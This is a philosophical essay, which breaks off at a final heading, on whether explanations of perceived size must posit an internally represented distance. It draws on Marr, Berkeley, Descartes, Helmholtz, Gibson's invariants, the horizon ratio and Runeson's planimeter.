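# Must explanations of perception posit quantities that the perceiving system represents?

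## Intermediate quantities in explaining a judgement of size

Explanations of perceptual judgements often include a quantity other than the one being judged. When someone judges the height of a tree across a field, the usual explanation includes the tree's distance. When someone judges how light a grey wall is, it includes the strength of the lamp. An *intermediate quantity* is a variable that an explanation places between the stimulus and the judgement in this way. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether the visual system must represent the intermediate quantity if such an explanation is correct, or need only behave as though it did. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same question when a network estimates sizes or depths from a photograph.

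Judgements of size are the oldest example. *Perception as Unconscious Inference* (Hatfield, 2001) reports that Euclid equated an object's apparent size with the angle it takes up at the eye, and that Ptolemy argued some five centuries later that apparent size also depends on distance. Ptolemy's view is still taught. According to *Size/Distance Relationships*, a section of a City University of New York textbook, the brain judges an object's size by combining the size of its retinal image with cues to its depth.

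### The size formula

An object's *visual angle* is the angle between two lines drawn from its opposite edges to the eye or camera. The derivation in York University's *Calculation of Visual Angle* begins by cutting the object in half. If an object of size S faces the viewer at distance D, half of it makes a right triangle with sides S/2 and D and an angle of A/2 at the eye. So tan(A/2) = (S/2)/D, which rearranges to

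S = 2D tan(A/2).

For small angles measured in radians (a radian is about 57 degrees), the tangent is almost equal to the angle, so the formula simplifies to S ≈ A × D.

An object that spans a visual angle of 0.1 radian, a little under 6 degrees, at a distance of 10 m is about 1 m across. This is the product of the angle and the distance, and the exact formula differs from it by less than a millimetre. If the angle is halved to 0.05 radian and the distance doubled to 20 m, the product is still 1 m, so the two views could be of the same object before and after it moved away. But if the angle stays at 0.1 radian while the distance doubles, the object must be 2 m across. Ptolemy's own illustration was of this last kind, with two objects of different sizes under one visual angle. The angle alone does not fix the size, so anyone checking a judgement of size also needs the distance or something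 equivalent to it.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula is true of the object, the eye and the space between them, and would be equally true if the eye were replaced by a camera with no film. It therefore doesn't show how a system arrives at S.

D itself cannot be part of the process, because physical quantities cannot enter mental processing, as Hershenson's textbook chapter *Empiricist View* states. A distance of ten metres affects a brain only through the traces it leaves in the light or in the muscles of the eyes. Such a trace is a *cue*, a feature of the stimulus that correlates with some property of the scene. Height in the image is a cue to distance, because more distant things on the ground usually appear higher up, closer to the horizon. The inward turn of the two eyes (vergence) and the focusing of the lens (accommodation) also provide cues to distance. Cues differ a good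 deal in quality. Linton's *Do we see scale* gives figures for objects within reach. When vergence indicates a change of 10 cm in distance, people on average see a change of 8.6 cm, but when only accommodation indicates it, they see a change of 2.7 cm. Linton reports this as the general consensus but has doubts about the vergence experiments.

Suppose for simplicity that some cue c always equals 1/D, where D is the distance in metres, so that c is 0.1 at 10 m and 0.05 at 20 m. One device takes the reciprocal of c, holds the result (10 or 20) in an internal state, and multiplies it by the visual angle. Another device divides the visual angle by c, which gives 0.1/0.1 = 1 at 10 m and 0.05/0.05 = 1 at 20 m. The second device gives the same answers as the first without ever computing D.

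The choice of cue doesn't matter here. If D = g(c) and S = f(A, D), then S = f(A, g(c)), which is a function h of A and c. A system can compute h by any method that yields the right values, including a large table with an entry for every pair of angle and cue. If one system computes a function in two steps, another can compute the same function without having the result of the first step. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell the two systems apart.

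In a *mediated explanation* of the size judgement, the system reaches the judgement through a state that represents distance. In a *direct explanation*, the system responds to a combined variable in the stimulus, such as the ratio A/c, and has no state that represents distance. The philosopher Frances Egan, in the encyclopedia article *Vision* (2010), defines direct theorists more narrowly, as those who deny that the processes between the retina and the percept have any correct psychological description, however complicated the neural account may be. This position is stronger than denying that the system represents distance, since a psychologist could hold that the visual system represents the ratio A/c, and even calculates with it, but does not represent distance.

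A direct route always exists, but that does not make it likely. A system with a separate state for distance can use that state for judging size, reaching and walking, and can improve all three at once when it learns a new cue. A table of angles and cues offers neither advantage, and it grows quickly. With 100 values each for the angle and one cue, it needs 10,000 entries, and a second cue with 100 values raises that to a million. These considerations of efficiency are reasons to expect mediation in a versatile animal, but they have to be weighed against evidence about the particular system, which the formula's success in describing people's judgements does not provide.

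### Four meanings of "posits distance"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "posits". A psychologist whose explanation posits distance may be making any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing in a group of neurons or of activation in one layer of a network. Its *content* is what it represents, which determines when the vehicle is accurate and when it is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the example of an experience as of a red sphere, which is accurate only if there is a red sphere in front of the perceiver. Similarly, a vehicle with the content "20 m away" is mistaken when the object is 10 m away. If the visual angle is 0.1 radian, this mistake should make the judgement of size 2 m instead of 1 m.

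The *task claim* is only that distance belongs in a description of the problem. The housefly, an example Marr (1982) takes from the work of Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio, illustrates this. One of the fly's flight-control systems chases any patch of a certain angular size, steering by the patch's direction and how fast that direction is changing. The chase ends in an interception if the patch is another fly a few inches away, but fails if it is an elephant at 100 yards. The fly can confuse the two because, by the size formula, a 7 mm fly at 10 cm and a 6.4 m animal at 91 m both subtend 0.07 radian. To explain why the fly usually succeeds, a biologist has to mention that its usual targets are near. Yet the fly has no state that differs between near and far targets of the same angular size. The nearness is a fact about where flies live, and evolution has fixed the controls to suit it.

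The *covariation claim* is that some internal state varies with distance. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call this relation sensitivity. They measure it by dividing the information that the state carries about the feature, I(s; r), by the total uncertainty about the feature, H(s), which gives a value between 0 and 1. A state can score well merely because it registers something correlated with distance. Suppose that every object is 1 m wide and stands at 10 m or 20 m, with equal probability. A state that registers only visual angle then identifies the distance every time, so its sensitivity to distance is 1. If objects 2 m wide are added, with all four combinations of width and distance equally likely, an angle of 0.1 radian could come from a small near object or a large far one. The sensitivity drops to 0.5,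 still well above zero. Pohl and colleagues describe a stricter test, which holds the rival feature fixed. Among objects that all subtend 0.1 radian, a state that registers only the angle carries no information about distance. A researcher who trains a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity off a network's internal activations, is also testing a covariation claim, and the probe may likewise succeed by using a correlated feature.

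The *use claim* is that the system uses such a state as distance in producing the judgement. Pohl and colleagues call use "functionality", and insist that it is causal and that correlations cannot establish it. Their model case is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, which biased the animals' reports towards the direction of motion that those neurons respond to most strongly. A parallel experiment on size would keep the light at the eye constant, with a visual angle of 0.1 radian, and switch the candidate state from its value for 10 m to its value for 20 m. If the system uses the state as distance, the judgement should go from 1 m to 2 m. Showing only that the judgement changes would not be enough, because a state that tracks distance might also, say, make the viewer more alert and so raise all judgements by an amount unrelated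 to the formula.

Finally, the *awareness claim* is that the viewer consciously sees how far away the object is. Berkeley relied on something like it when he objected to the geometers of his day that he was not conscious of any lines and angles. But the visual system can use distance without the viewer experiencing it. Hershenson points out that perceived distance and perceived size are both outcomes of seeing that arise at the same moment, so one cannot cause the other. For this reason some theorists have introduced *registered distance*, a value that the visual system uses whether or not the viewer perceives or can report it. Hershenson adds that the notion is controversial even among those who favour this kind of theory.

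The dispute over intermediate quantities is mainly about the use claim. Hardly anyone denies that distance is part of the geometry of the task, and covariation is too common to settle much. Since Alhazen in the eleventh century, defenders of unnoticed reasoning in vision have granted that perceivers are not aware of it, but they must still hold that the visual system uses the premises. Hatfield argues that theorists who explain perception as inference commit themselves to the psychological reality of the premises and conclusions, so the visual system must have the resources to grasp them. Hatfield contrasts this with information in the engineer's sense, which a state can carry without the system having any access to it. A tree's rings carry information about its age in that sense, although the tree does not use it.

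In a wider debate, realists about representation disagree with philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who treat talk of what a system represents as a useful stance towards it rather than a literal claim about its states. The realists' main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that perceptual psychologists identify perceptual states by the shapes, sizes and colours those states represent, and that their science works. This gives some support to the view that the system represents size, which the viewer reports. It gives much less support to the view that the system represents distance as a step towards judging size. A realist about the final percept can still think that the system reached it without first representing distance.

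### Marr's three levels

Marr's book *Vision* contains the scheme that most later writers use to sort claims of this kind. On Marr's account, a full understanding of any information-processing device has three levels. The top level, the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level covers the representations the device uses and the algorithm that turns its input into its output. The bottom level covers the hardware.

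Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because addition fits how people think bills should work. They think buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods on the counter should not affect the total. A register can add in many ways. It might store the prices as decimal numerals and carry digits from right to left, or it might convert them to binary first. Wires and transistors can carry out the same right-to-left procedure as a child with a pencil.

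For size, the top level contains the formula and the reasons it holds. The choice between multiplying by a stored distance and dividing an angle by a cue is a choice between algorithms. The four claims fit these levels as follows.

| Claim | In the size example | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The correct answer depends on D | Computational theory |
| Covariation | Some state differs between 10 m and 20 m at the same visual angle | Hardware |
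| Use | The system multiplies A by the value of that state | Representation and algorithm |
| Awareness | The viewer sees the object as 10 m away | None of the three |

Covariation belongs at the bottom level because we can establish that a physical state covaries with the scene without knowing the state's function. Awareness has no level of its own. A theorist who counts experienced distance as an output of vision could place it at the top level, alongside size, but that would not show that vision uses experienced distance to determine size.

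On this scheme, a finding at one level is weak evidence about another. Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons. He thought that experiments on what people see bear on algorithms more directly, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information. Marr and Poggio, for example, published one algorithm for matching the images of the two eyes in 1976 and another in 1979, both based on the same computational theory. Mainly because of perceptual experiments, they came to believe that the brain does not use the first but uses something close to the second. Behavioural evidence can therefore distinguish two procedures with the same goal if they fail in different ways, but not if they compute exactly the same function, errors included.

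McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that Marr's middle level, the algorithm, need not be a single level, and prefers to treat the three levels as kinds of question that one can ask about a system at any grain of description. In the programming language Lisp, fetching the first item of a list is a single step, and the program doesn't specify how the machine carries it out. Judging size could likewise be one step in a coarse description of vision and several in a finer one, with one of those steps yielding a distance. Two researchers who disagree about whether distance figures in the algorithm may therefore be describing the same system at different grains. Anyone who claims that the system uses distance has to specify the grain or, better, identify the state that represents distance.

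## The argument that perceiving requires calculating, and Berkeley's objection

Descartes's *Optics* (1637) specifies the quantities that go into a judgement of distance. It compares a person with two eyes to a blind man who touches one object with two sticks. The man doesn't know how long the sticks are, but he can tell where they meet, "as if by a natural geometry", because he knows the distance between his hands and the angle each stick makes with the line between them. Two eyes turned towards the same point form the same kind of triangle, with the lines of sight in place of the sticks.

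One side of a triangle and the angles at its two ends fix the rest. If the eyes are a distance b apart and the object is straight ahead, both angles have the same value α, and the distance is

D = (b/2) tan α.

If the eyes are 6 cm apart and fixate an object 30 cm away, α is 84.3 degrees, whose tangent is 10, so D = 3 × 10 = 30 cm. At 60 cm, α is 87.1 degrees, whose tangent is 20. Moving the object from 30 to 60 cm therefore narrows the angle at which the lines of sight meet by 5.7 degrees, while moving it from 10 to 20 m narrows that angle by less than 0.2 degrees. Descartes knew that the angles hardly change for far objects, and thought this was why people seem unable to form an idea of any distance beyond one or two hundred feet.

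Descartes used this limit to explain perceived size. He thought people judge an object's size by comparing the size of its image in the eye with what they know or believe about its distance. The sun and moon are each about a hundredth as wide as they are distant, so if they seem one or two hundred feet away, they should look one or two feet across. Descartes thought they do look that size. His explanation adds something to the geometry, because it explains a mistaken size by a mistaken distance. But both figures are his own impressions, and he may have derived one from the other.

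It is less clear that Descartes thought of the perceiver as calculating. When the eye changes shape to focus, he writes, a part of the brain changes too, and nature has arranged for that change to make the soul perceive the distance, without any reasoning. But when he describes a single eye looking at an object from two positions in turn, he compares the mental act to a surveyor's reasoning. Many interpreters think the two-eyed case also involves calculation, but *Natural Geometry in Descartes and Kepler* (2015) offers a purely physiological reading of it. So even the theory that gave natural geometry its name may have described a bodily mechanism that produces the same result as a geometer's calculation without calculating.

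### The argument from the ambiguity of the image

There is also a general argument for calculation in vision, which doesn't depend on Descartes' triangle. It goes roughly like this:

1. Many different scenes could produce the same image.
2. Perceivers nevertheless settle on one scene, and usually on the right one.
3. They could do so only by combining the image with further information in a calculation.
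4. So the perceiving system represents the terms of that calculation.

*Information Is Where You Find It* describes the modern textbook version of the argument. In this version, recovering a scene from its image is an "ill-posed" problem, meaning that it has no unique solution, and prior knowledge has to supply what the image lacks.

Berkeley, the argument's most famous critic, accepted that the image is ambiguous. Distance is a line pointing straight at the eye, so it projects to a single point however long it is. Lightness is ambiguous too, because the light L that reaches the eye is, in Hatfield's notation, the product of the illumination I and the surface's reflectance R. A surface that reflects 80% of the light from a lamp of 50 units sends 40 units to the eye, and so does a surface that reflects 40% of the light from a lamp of 100 units. The ambiguity is real for one eye and one still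 image, but it is less obvious that ordinary seeing is like this. Two eyes at a known separation already fix the distance of a near object, as the triangle shows, and *Information Is Where You Find It* disputes the textbook premise altogether, in the tradition of the psychologist James Gibson.

The claim that people usually settle on the right scene is fairly safe if limited to ordinary objects at moderate distances. But Descartes called all our means of recognising distance highly unreliable.

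The claim about calculation is harder to assess because it combines two ideas, that perception depends on something besides the image and that the system calculates with it. If an image fits two scenes and a system reliably picks the right one, something besides the image must make the difference, but that may be the way the system is built. *Recognizing why vision is inferential* (Ritchie 2022) discusses discs shaded from light to dark. People see a disc that is lighter at the top as bulging and one that is lighter at the bottom as hollow, as though they assumed that light comes from above. The visual system may represent this assumption and reason from it. Or it may be wired to interpret that pattern of shading as a bulge, without containing any premise about light. Bayesian models, which express such assumptions as probabilities, are compatible with either explanation.

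The final step, from needing information to representing its terms, is in my view the weakest, and an old camera's rangefinder shows why.

The rangefinder has two windows a fixed distance apart. The photographer turns a ring until two images coincide, then reads the distance to the subject off a scale. Its maker needed trigonometry and the distance between the windows to work out where to put the marks on the scale, but no part of the finished instrument represents that distance. If someone moved the windows further apart, every reading would be wrong, and the only remedy would be a new scale.

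If the spacing of the marks counts as an implicit representation of the separation, then any system that gets the right answers represents whatever those answers depend on, and the conclusion is no longer informative about how the system works. On a stricter reading, the system must have a separate state for the separation, which it can update. Egan points out that geometric theories never explained how the visual system could get this value, since people don't perceive the distance between their own eyes and it changes as they grow. If a child's eyes grew from 5 to 6 cm apart and the system went on using 5 cm, it would place an object at 30 cm only 25 cm away. A system with a stored separation could correct this error at all distances by changing one number. A system that had only learned which distance goes with each turn of the eyes would have to relearn the pairings, and practice at arm's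 length might not help it at 2 m. The two systems would therefore recover differently, even if they ended up making the same judgements.

### Berkeley's three objections

In *An Essay Towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709), Berkeley denies that people judge distance by lines and angles. His argument starts in section 10 with the principle that an idea we do not perceive cannot be our means of perceiving another. For example, we cannot see a man's shame in his blush unless we see the redness. In section 12 he adds that nobody perceives the lines and angles of optics, and that people untrained in the subject never think of them. He asks readers to check this against their own experience. In section 14 he also objects that the lines and angles do not exist in nature, and are only a hypothesis that mathematicians brought into optics so that they could treat it geometrically.

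The principle in section 10 is plausible if a "means" is evidence that the person consults, but not if it is any cause, since seeing depends on many events in the eye and brain that nobody perceives. In effect, Berkeley allows that vision uses a quantity only if the perceiver is aware of it. Hatfield finds this appeal to awareness weak on its face, because Berkeley's own theory includes mental processes that people don't notice. But Hatfield also suggests a defence. Some habits, such as a way of walking, can form without our noticing them, whereas intellectual skills seem to need attention before they become automatic, and nobody remembers having to work out distances by trigonometry. This defence has some force if the geometry is learned, but much less if it is innate, and the Latin passage from Descartes that Berkeley quotes in his appendix describes it as innate in everyone.

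Berkeley overstates his case in section 14. The angle between the directions in which the eyes point is as real as the angle between two walls, even though no physical lines run from the eyes to the object. His position is more defensible if he means only that the perceiver need not use a geometer's description of the eyes. Egan takes his underlying complaint to be that the visual system has no access to the information the calculation requires. That objection doesn't depend on consciousness, and the distance between the eyes is a good example of such information.

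Berkeley also had some evidence, from a case the mathematician Isaac Barrow had found. Writers on optics held that a person using one eye judges distance by how much the rays from a point spread apart as they enter the pupil. Widely spreading rays should make the point look near, and parallel rays should make it look extremely far away. In Barrow's case, a convex lens bends the rays so that they are converging when they reach the eye. On this theory, the point should look farther away than anything else. But it never looks farther than it really is, and as the eye moves back from the lens, the point seems to come closer until it becomes a blur.

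Berkeley's explanation is that people judge distance by the blur itself. Things very close to the eye look blurred, so people learn to take more blur to mean less distance. Converging rays also blur the image, so viewers wrongly judge the point to be getting nearer. He predicts in section 37 that an extremely short-sighted person, for whom blur normally goes with greater distance, would see the point recede. This is a good argument of the kind Marr later recommended, since it separates two procedures by the mistakes they produce. It counts against the view that people judge distance by the spread of the rays. But a system that calculated distance from blur would make the same mistake as one that had merely learned to associate blur with nearness, so Barrow's lens does not rule out calculation.

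### Learned cues in place of geometry

In Berkeley's own theory, blur is one of several cues to distance. Another is the feeling of our eyes turning inwards when an object comes near. A third is the feeling of straining the eye, which keeps the object sharp for a while if it comes nearer still. Through constant experience the mind connects each of these cues with a distance, which it knows originally from touch and movement. Afterwards the cue brings the distance to mind at once, as a familiar word brings its meaning. The cue needs no logical connection to the distance. Berkeley says that if distant things had always looked more blurred than near ones, the blur that now makes a thing seem to approach would make it seem to retreat.

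Berkeley predicted that someone born blind who gained sight would at first have no idea of distance by sight, whereas they would see distances straight away if people judged distance by natural geometry. This comparison bears on whether the ability is learned, but not on whether people learn an association or a calculation. There is even some dispute about the place of learning in Berkeley's theory. *Berkeley on the Language of Nature and the Objects of Vision* interprets the link between visual signs and distances as a natural language in which people are fluent without having learned it. This is hard to reconcile with section 20, where Berkeley calls judgements of distance with two eyes "entirely the result of experience".

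Section 53, on size, is the most important passage for the question of intermediate quantities. The geometers supposed that people first get an object's distance and then use it to work out the object's size. Berkeley replies that the same cues suggest size as immediately as they suggest distance, and independently of it, so he explains judged size directly, without a prior step of working out distance. For example, a faint appearance suggests both that a thing is far away and that it is large. Familiar shapes also matter, since the same visible extent suggests a much greater size in the shape of a tower than in the shape of a man.

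Both theories predict that judgements of size and distance will usually go together. The geometers think judged distance determines judged size, while Berkeley thinks both judgements come from the same cues, so a correlation between them fits either theory. Changing the internal estimate of distance while keeping the cues the same could distinguish the theories, because on Berkeley's theory the judged size should not change.

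In section 38, Berkeley still allows that a theorist can use geometry to compute an object's apparent distance from the spread of its rays, because the spread determines the blur and the mind judges distance by the blur. The theorist's formula may then predict people's judgements very well even though it contains a quantity that plays no part in their thinking.

### Unconscious inference

Berkeley found it "altogether incomprehensible" that he could draw conclusions from the turn of his eyes without knowing it. Alhazen had answered a worry like this some seven centuries earlier. In an example that Hatfield recounts, someone exclaims at how effective a sword is, and the listener immediately understands that the sword is sharp. The conclusion depends on a general premise, that effective swords are sharp, but the listener doesn't put it into words or notice using it. Alhazen thought perceptual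 judgements work the same way, but are faster and more habitual.

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the idea its classic modern form. In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), he treats sensations as signs of their causes, which they need not resemble any more than a word resembles its object. We learn what the signs mean by moving about and finding out how our sensations change. In Hatfield's example, a perceiver learns in this way that light striking the right side of the retina comes from the left. Given a new sensation from the right side, the perceiver unconsciously concludes that there is a light on the left.

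Helmholtz explains this inference entirely by the association of ideas, so he is closer to Berkeley than the word "inference" suggests. His explanation requires only sensations, memories of sensations and the connections between them. A perceiver could make such inferences without representing an angle or the distance between the eyes, so the claim that perception involves unconscious inference does not by itself support the final step of the argument from ambiguity.

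The psychologist Irvin Rock made a much stronger claim in 1983. As Hatfield describes the theory, the visual system contains descriptions in an internal language and reasons from them by the rules of predicate logic. It infers an object's size by combining a general rule with the current values of visual angle and distance. Distance is then literally a premise, so the explanation is mediated.

Rock had to separate this reasoning from ordinary thought, because knowing the truth often makes no difference to what we see. In the Gelb effect, a black disc looks white when a spotlight in a dark room lights only the disc. The illusion disappears when someone moves white paper into the beam, and returns as soon as the paper is gone, although the viewer now knows that the disc is black.

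Because of this separation, Rock has to give the visual system its own concepts and powers of reasoning, whereas Alhazen and Descartes could say that perception uses those of the intellect. This requirement is fairly modest for size, since the system needs only a few spatial concepts and a rule, but it is harder to meet for colour. Some models describe the visual system as estimating a surface's reflectance function, which is the proportion of light the surface reflects at each wavelength. Hatfield objects that people acquired this concept only after Newton, whereas human colour vision is hundreds of thousands of years older. He proposes instead that the visual system carries information about reflectance and transforms it without making any inference.

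Introspection was the only evidence that Berkeley and his opponents could both consult. If awareness is no longer the test, introspection can't show whether a premise is present, and his opponents need another way to tell a premise from a mere cause. In a passage that Hatfield translates, Helmholtz relies on the result, saying that no conscious inference occurs but that the process does the essential work of one. A table of angles and cues would pass that test too. Speed can't distinguish inference from association either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts visual inferences at between a tenth and a third of a second, before the person has any awareness of what they will see. That rules out conscious deliberation, but a well-practised association could be just as quick.

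### Invariance instead of ambiguity

Ritchie thinks that vision involves unconscious inference, but that the ambiguity of the image is a poor reason to believe this. At any one moment, an image fits many scenes, but a system with suitable built-in constraints might resolve the ambiguity without drawing on past experience. Recognition presents the reverse problem, because one object can produce endlessly many images. Someone who knows ospreys will never see one twice in exactly the same light, position and distance, but can recognise the next one at a glance. To do this, the visual system has to extend what it has learned from past cases to a new case that differs from all of them, as we do when we reason by induction.

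According to Ritchie, explanations of recognition all have the visual system compare a representation of the present object with representations in memory, even though researchers disagree about whether the brain stores three-dimensional models of objects or collections of views. On one version, the object's visible features determine a point in a space of possible appearances, and ospreys occupy a region of that space. If the point falls in the region, the system classifies the object as an osprey. It can misclassify a goshawk as an osprey, so the stored state has a content that can be wrong. Ritchie doesn't require the system to represent the rule it uses to make the comparison. If every inference needed a represented rule, applying that rule would need another rule, and so on without end.

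This is a better argument than the one from ambiguity. People can learn to recognise objects that experimenters have invented, and a constraint fixed before birth could not specify what those objects look like. It is more doubtful that landing in a region of a feature space counts as "inference", and Ritchie acknowledges that this claim requires further assumptions.

The argument gives little support, however, to the claim that the visual system represents distance. Ritchie associates the stability of perceived size with the ambiguity problem, not with invariance. A system can also recognise an object at many distances without estimating any of them. If an osprey's wings span 60 units of the image and its body 20, then at twice the distance they span about 30 and 10, and the ratio is still 3 to 1. A system that stores this ratio could recognise the bird in both images. It could then judge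 the bird's size by retrieving the wingspan, about 1.6 m, from memory, without any state that represents its distance. In Berkeley's example, the shape of a tower suggests a great size in much the same way.

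## Detecting a combined variable without its components

As an osprey's distance changes, the ratio of its wingspan to its body length stays the same in the image. The American psychologist James Gibson (1904–79) built a general theory of vision on patterns of this kind, which he called *invariants*. He argued that the image seems ambiguous only because theorists consider a single picture on a motionless retina instead of the changing light that reaches a moving observer. How that light changes depends on the layout of the surrounding surfaces. Some variables in it *specify* properties of the scene, meaning that in the animal's normal surroundings the variable has a certain value only when the scene has a certain property. An animal that responds to such a variable doesn't have to work the property out from other quantities.

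For example, when an observer at distance D approaches a post of width S at speed v, the post's visual angle is about S/D and grows at a rate of about Sv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives D/v, the time until the collision. At 20 m and 10 m/s, a post 1 m wide has a visual angle of 0.05 radian, which grows by 0.025 radian per second, so the collision is 2 seconds away. At 10 m and 5 m/s, the angle is 0.1 radian and grows by 0.05 radian per second, which again gives 2 seconds. An animal that brakes when this quotient falls to 2 seconds doesn't need to estimate the post's size or distance, or its own speed.

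In the unpublished manuscript *Transparency and Occlusion*, Gibson (1969) objected to Berkeley's premise that distance is a line pointing straight at the eye. Points at different distances along the ground project to different places on the retina and form a gradient. Suppose a viewer's eyes are 1.6 m above a floor of 1 m tiles, with an upright sheet of glass 1 m in front of them. A point on the floor D metres away appears on the glass 1.6/D metres below the horizon. The tile between 10 and 11 m away is 1.45 cm tall on the glass, and the tile between 20 and 21 m away is 0.38 cm tall. This gradient removes much of the ambiguity that Berkeley described, as long as the tiles are equal in size. A floor whose tiles got steadily smaller would look longer than it is.

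### The horizon ratio

A standard example in Gibson's tradition concerns size. For an observer on flat ground, the line of sight to the horizon is level, so it crosses every taller object at the observer's eye height. A viewer whose eyes are 1.6 m above the ground sees the horizon cut across a bus, a tree and a house 1.6 m up.

Let the object's height be H, its distance D and the observer's eye height E. On the sheet of glass, the whole object is H/D tall and the part of it below the horizon is E/D tall. The *horizon ratio* is the first of these divided by the second:

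(H/D) / (E/D) = H/E.

The distance cancels. If the object is 2.4 m tall and the eyes are 1.6 m up, the two lengths are 0.24 and 0.16 at 10 m, and 0.06 and 0.04 at 40 m. The ratio is 1.5 both times, so the object is one and a half eye heights tall. (The lengths have to be those on a flat sheet. With angles at the eye instead, the ratio is still about 1.5 at 10 m but rises to 1.67 at 1 m.)

Using the ratio to judge height still assumes that the ground is level, that the object stands on it, and that the observer can see the horizon or locate it some other way, which can be difficult in a wood. The ratio also gives height in units of eye height, and converting it to metres requires the observer's eye height in metres. An animal may never need to convert, because a branch at 0.9 eye heights will hit a walker who doesn't duck, whatever the walker's height in metres.

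The judgement is wrong when one of these assumptions fails. If the 2.4 m object stands on a bank 0.4 m high, the horizon crosses it only 1.2 m above its base. The ratio is then 2, and an observer who relies on it should judge the object to be 3.2 m tall.

But a system that uses distance can make the same mistake. Suppose it calculates distance from how far below the horizon the object's base appears, D = E/b, and then multiplies that distance by the image's height h to get size. On flat ground, it gets a distance of 1.6/0.16 = 10 m and a size of 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 m. With the object on the bank, it gets a distance of 1.6/0.12 = 13.3 m and a size of 13.3 × 0.24 = 3.2 m. Since (E/b) × h equals E × (h/b), the two procedures always give the same answer, even when it is wrong. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to supply a second cue to distance, such as the inward turn of the eyes, and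 change it while keeping the horizon ratio the same. A system that combines its distance cues and then computes size should change its judgement of size, whereas one that relies on the ratio should not.

One might still object that a system must register both terms of a ratio before it can divide one by the other. It would then have replaced one intermediate quantity with two others.

### A wheel that measures area

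Runeson (1977), in *On the possibility of "smart" perceptual mechanisms*, answered this kind of objection with the example of the polar planimeter, a surveyor's instrument that measures the area of a shape on a map. With a ruler, a person finds the area of a rectangle by measuring its length and width and multiplying them, but the planimeter gives the area of a rectangle or a lake without measuring length or width.

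A polar planimeter consists of two rods joined by a hinge. A pin fixes the free end of the first rod to the table, and the free end of the second carries a pointer, which the user runs once around the outline of a figure. A small wheel rests on the paper with its axle parallel to the second rod. As Knill (2000) explains in *The Planimeter and the Theorem of Green*, the wheel measures only motion at right angles to that rod. It rolls when the rod moves sideways and slides without turning when the rod moves lengthwise.

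Suppose first that the rod, of length k, moves without changing direction. It sweeps over a parallelogram, and Whistler Alley's *The Planimeter* notes that the distance m rolled by the wheel is the parallelogram's height, so the area is km. The rod also swings about its hinge, which makes the wheel roll a little further. But once the pointer is back where it started, the rod has swung as far one way as the other (provided that the pin is outside the shape), so the extra rolling cancels. The area between the hinge's path and the near side of the outline also cancels, because the rod sweeps over it once in each direction. The area that remains is the area inside the outline, which equals k times the net distance rolled.

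With a rod of 20 cm, tracing a rectangle of 10 by 6 cm turns the wheel through a net 3 cm, since 20 × 3 = 60. Tracing a rectangle of 12 by 5 cm, or a leaf with an area of 60 cm², also gives 3 cm. No part of the instrument has one state for a length of 10 cm and another for a length of 12 cm.

Runeson called such devices "smart" and contrasted them with "rote" ones, which consist of many simple components of a few kinds and can take on a new task with a new program. A smart device has a few specialised parts that exploit the peculiarities of one task, so each new task needs a new invention. The planimeter, for example, can't measure the length of the outline it traces. Runeson suggested that perceptual mechanisms might be smart in this sense.

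A blog post, *Planimeter perception* (2015), accepts this as an account of what the instrument does but asks how it works, and whether it relies on an intermediate quantity after all, the distance rolled.

When the pointer is back at its starting place, the distance rolled is the area in other units, with 1 cm of rolling for every 20 cm². At that point it is the answer rather than a step towards it. Halfway round, the wheel's position records the net sideways travel so far, which does not correspond to the area of any part of the shape. The final reading depends on that position, so if someone stops halfway and turns the wheel by an extra half centimetre, the result will be wrong by 10 cm². This is the kind of evidence that the use claim calls for, so the claim holds for the wheel.

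So the objection is right that the planimeter's answer depends on an internal variable, but this doesn't show that the planimeter has a state for length or width. An explanation is direct or mediated only with respect to a particular quantity. The planimeter's measurement of area is direct with respect to length and width, and arguably mediated with respect to sideways travel. Similarly, a visual system might judge size without any state for distance and still have states for the two parts of the horizon ratio, or for some quantity that no textbook mentions.

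### Whether detection has parts

Ullman (1980), in *Against Direct Perception*, defended the view that mental processes are computations on internal representations. He argued against Gibson that detecting an invariant breaks down into steps that make sense without any mention of neurons. Ullman took Gibson to claim that the link between a stimulus and a percept has no meaningful parts, so that psychologists could find out which patterns of light go with which percepts, and the rest would be physiology.

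For example, Ullman proved a theorem in 1979 that, as Egan describes it, shows that three views of four points not all in one plane are enough to determine the shape of a rigid body. A mechanism that used this theorem would have to match the points in one view with those in the next and then find the rigid arrangement that fits all three. Each step can go wrong separately. The mechanism might mismatch two points on a rigid body, or it might match every point on a moving mass of jelly correctly and still assign the wrong shape because jelly isn't rigid.

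This is a strong reason to think that psychology can help explain how vision detects shape from motion, but a weaker reason to think that vision represents distance. The theorem concerns views without perspective, in which an object's image does not shrink as the object moves away, so the viewer's distance from the object does not enter the calculation.

Gibson offered little in place of such steps. He wrote that perceptual systems "resonate" to the information in the light, and his critics complained that this was only a metaphor. Egan reads him more sympathetically, as proposing that psychologists treat the mechanism as a black box and leave its workings to physiology. This division of labour is coherent, but it settles the question of intermediate quantities in advance, because psychologists would not examine the mechanism.

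The psychologist William Mace thought that Ullman had attacked a theory Gibson never held. Mace summarized Gibson as claiming that images and representations do not mediate our perception of the environment. For Gibson, seeing Niagara Falls is direct and seeing a picture of it is not, because a visitor to the falls can walk around and look from other places. Gibson also did not think of perception as pairing stimuli with percepts. Ullman's typical perceiver has to say what an unknown object is, whereas Gibson's is an animal finding its way around. Gibson was willing to divide this activity into parts, but the parts are interdependent adjustments of the body, head, eyes, pupil and lens.

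Mace corrects Ullman's account of Gibson and fairly objects that a theory of percepts should explain what they do for a moving animal. But knowing how the head and eyes move together is not enough to determine whether any state inside the head represents distance. Mace also concedes that Gibson gave no role to the processes Ullman wanted to explain.

### What "direct pickup" rules out

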